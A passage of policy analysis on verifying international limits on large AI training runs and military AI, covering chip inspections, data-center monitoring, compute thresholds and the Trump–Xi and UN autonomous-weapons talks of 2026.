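A treaty that limited all very large training runs wouldn't require inspectors to tell military projects from civilian ones. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) defends a version of this idea. It accepts Vaynman and Volpe's argument that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but makes an exception for superintelligence, meaning AI powerful enough to overwhelm the armed forces of a major state. Developing superintelligence would take the largest data centers, so the project would stand out from most civilian AI, and no economy or army could depend on the technology before it was built.

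The paper also predicts that states will accept imperfect verification, because a race could lead to war or to a loss of control over the system. Under its illustrative payoffs, after correcting two entries that were printed the wrong way round, a state should cooperate if it sees more than about an 11 percent chance that its rival will. Another example in the paper is far less hopeful. In it, the US government cares only about national survival and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. It will therefore go ahead, and would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China was doing the same. How good verification has to be thus depends heavily on how dangerous each government thinks its own project is.

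Superintelligence may also be harder to separate from ordinary AI than *The Manhattan Trap* suggests. The companies with the most powerful internal models also sell AI to the public, and a more capable successor to a commercial model could be both a better product and a step toward superintelligence. A limit low enough to be safe might therefore block products that people want.

### Checking chips while protecting secrets

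A large training run is hard to hide at a single site. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, would take 30,000 such chips about 96 days and need 42 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 35,000 American homes. If the developer split the run among 100 sites, each would need only 420 kilowatts, which would attract little attention.

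*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that developers are getting better at this kind of dispersed training. Its suggestions for finding hidden sites include infrared satellite images, records from data center equipment suppliers, and inspections for secret rooms during construction.

Some of the proposed checks on known sites reveal little about the models inside. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that inspectors could be counting chips and checking their identification numbers within a year. States could jointly watch data center entrances within two years, as they did at missile factories under an earlier nuclear treaty. Power use can also indicate whether a data center is training a model or running a finished one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025)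 would limit connection speeds between chips. Large-scale training needs many chips to exchange data constantly, so slower connections would hinder it but still let people use existing models.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes placing a device that both sides trust where a data center connects to the outside world. The device would record traffic for later checks, so inspectors wouldn't have to install equipment in each server. In the invented example above, a method that reduced the secrets lost per unit of inspection from 4 to 1 would cut the total loss from 20 to 5, and the state would accept the agreement.

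These methods are at very different stages of readiness. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers on-site inspections possible now, but they take a lot of work and can't provide continuous monitoring. The strictest level of checking, meant to catch a state that is deceiving inspectors, would include surprise visits and taking sample chips apart. Brundage and other researchers describe this level as "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

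Technical feasibility is also only part of the problem that Vaynman and Volpe describe. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce agreements through chips, explicitly leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, which include many of the reasons a government might give for keeping inspectors out. And if researchers find ways to train strong models with much less computing power, counting chips will reveal less. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore considers how to verify limits on research itself. Monitoring research would be far more intrusive than counting chips, and the paper acknowledges that work on verification could teach people how to evade the limits.

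### Limits on behavior and the talks of November 2026

Vaynman and Volpe also suggest limiting what states do with technologies in the dead zone instead of what they possess. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, for example, banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their manufacture. Other states can observe a gas attack without visiting a factory, but they can respond only after the damage is done.

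At a meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump warned that regulating AI could hamper innovation, while President Xi called for the technology to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

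A promise to keep humans involved limits behavior, but it lacks the Geneva Protocol's main advantage, which is that outsiders can see violations. A missile strike looks the same from outside whether or not an officer approved it. To check, a rival would need records from military command systems, which are among the things states most want to hide.

The two leaders had already agreed in September to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. This was probably easier to accept because each government can decide what to report and neither has to admit inspectors. A shared limit on computing power would be much harder, because China would have to declare its chips to the country that is trying to restrict its supply. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over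 AI chips and export controls remained after Shenzhen.

A UN conference on conventional weapons in Geneva ended on November 21 with a decision to draft rules on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person's approval. Experts have two years to write the text. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reported that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open. Midway through the conference, 98 states had supported a legally binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

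Such an agreement would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count drones, but Hickey points out that they would struggle to confirm which AI model a weapon uses, because its owner can change the software after they leave. An update might turn a drone that needs a pilot into one that doesn't. That fits Vaynman and Volpe's prediction, but the conference's rules and the interests of a few powerful states are enough to explain the outcome. Under the consensus rule, Russia could block a proposal that most other states wanted, and the talks had not got far enough for inspections to be the main obstacle.
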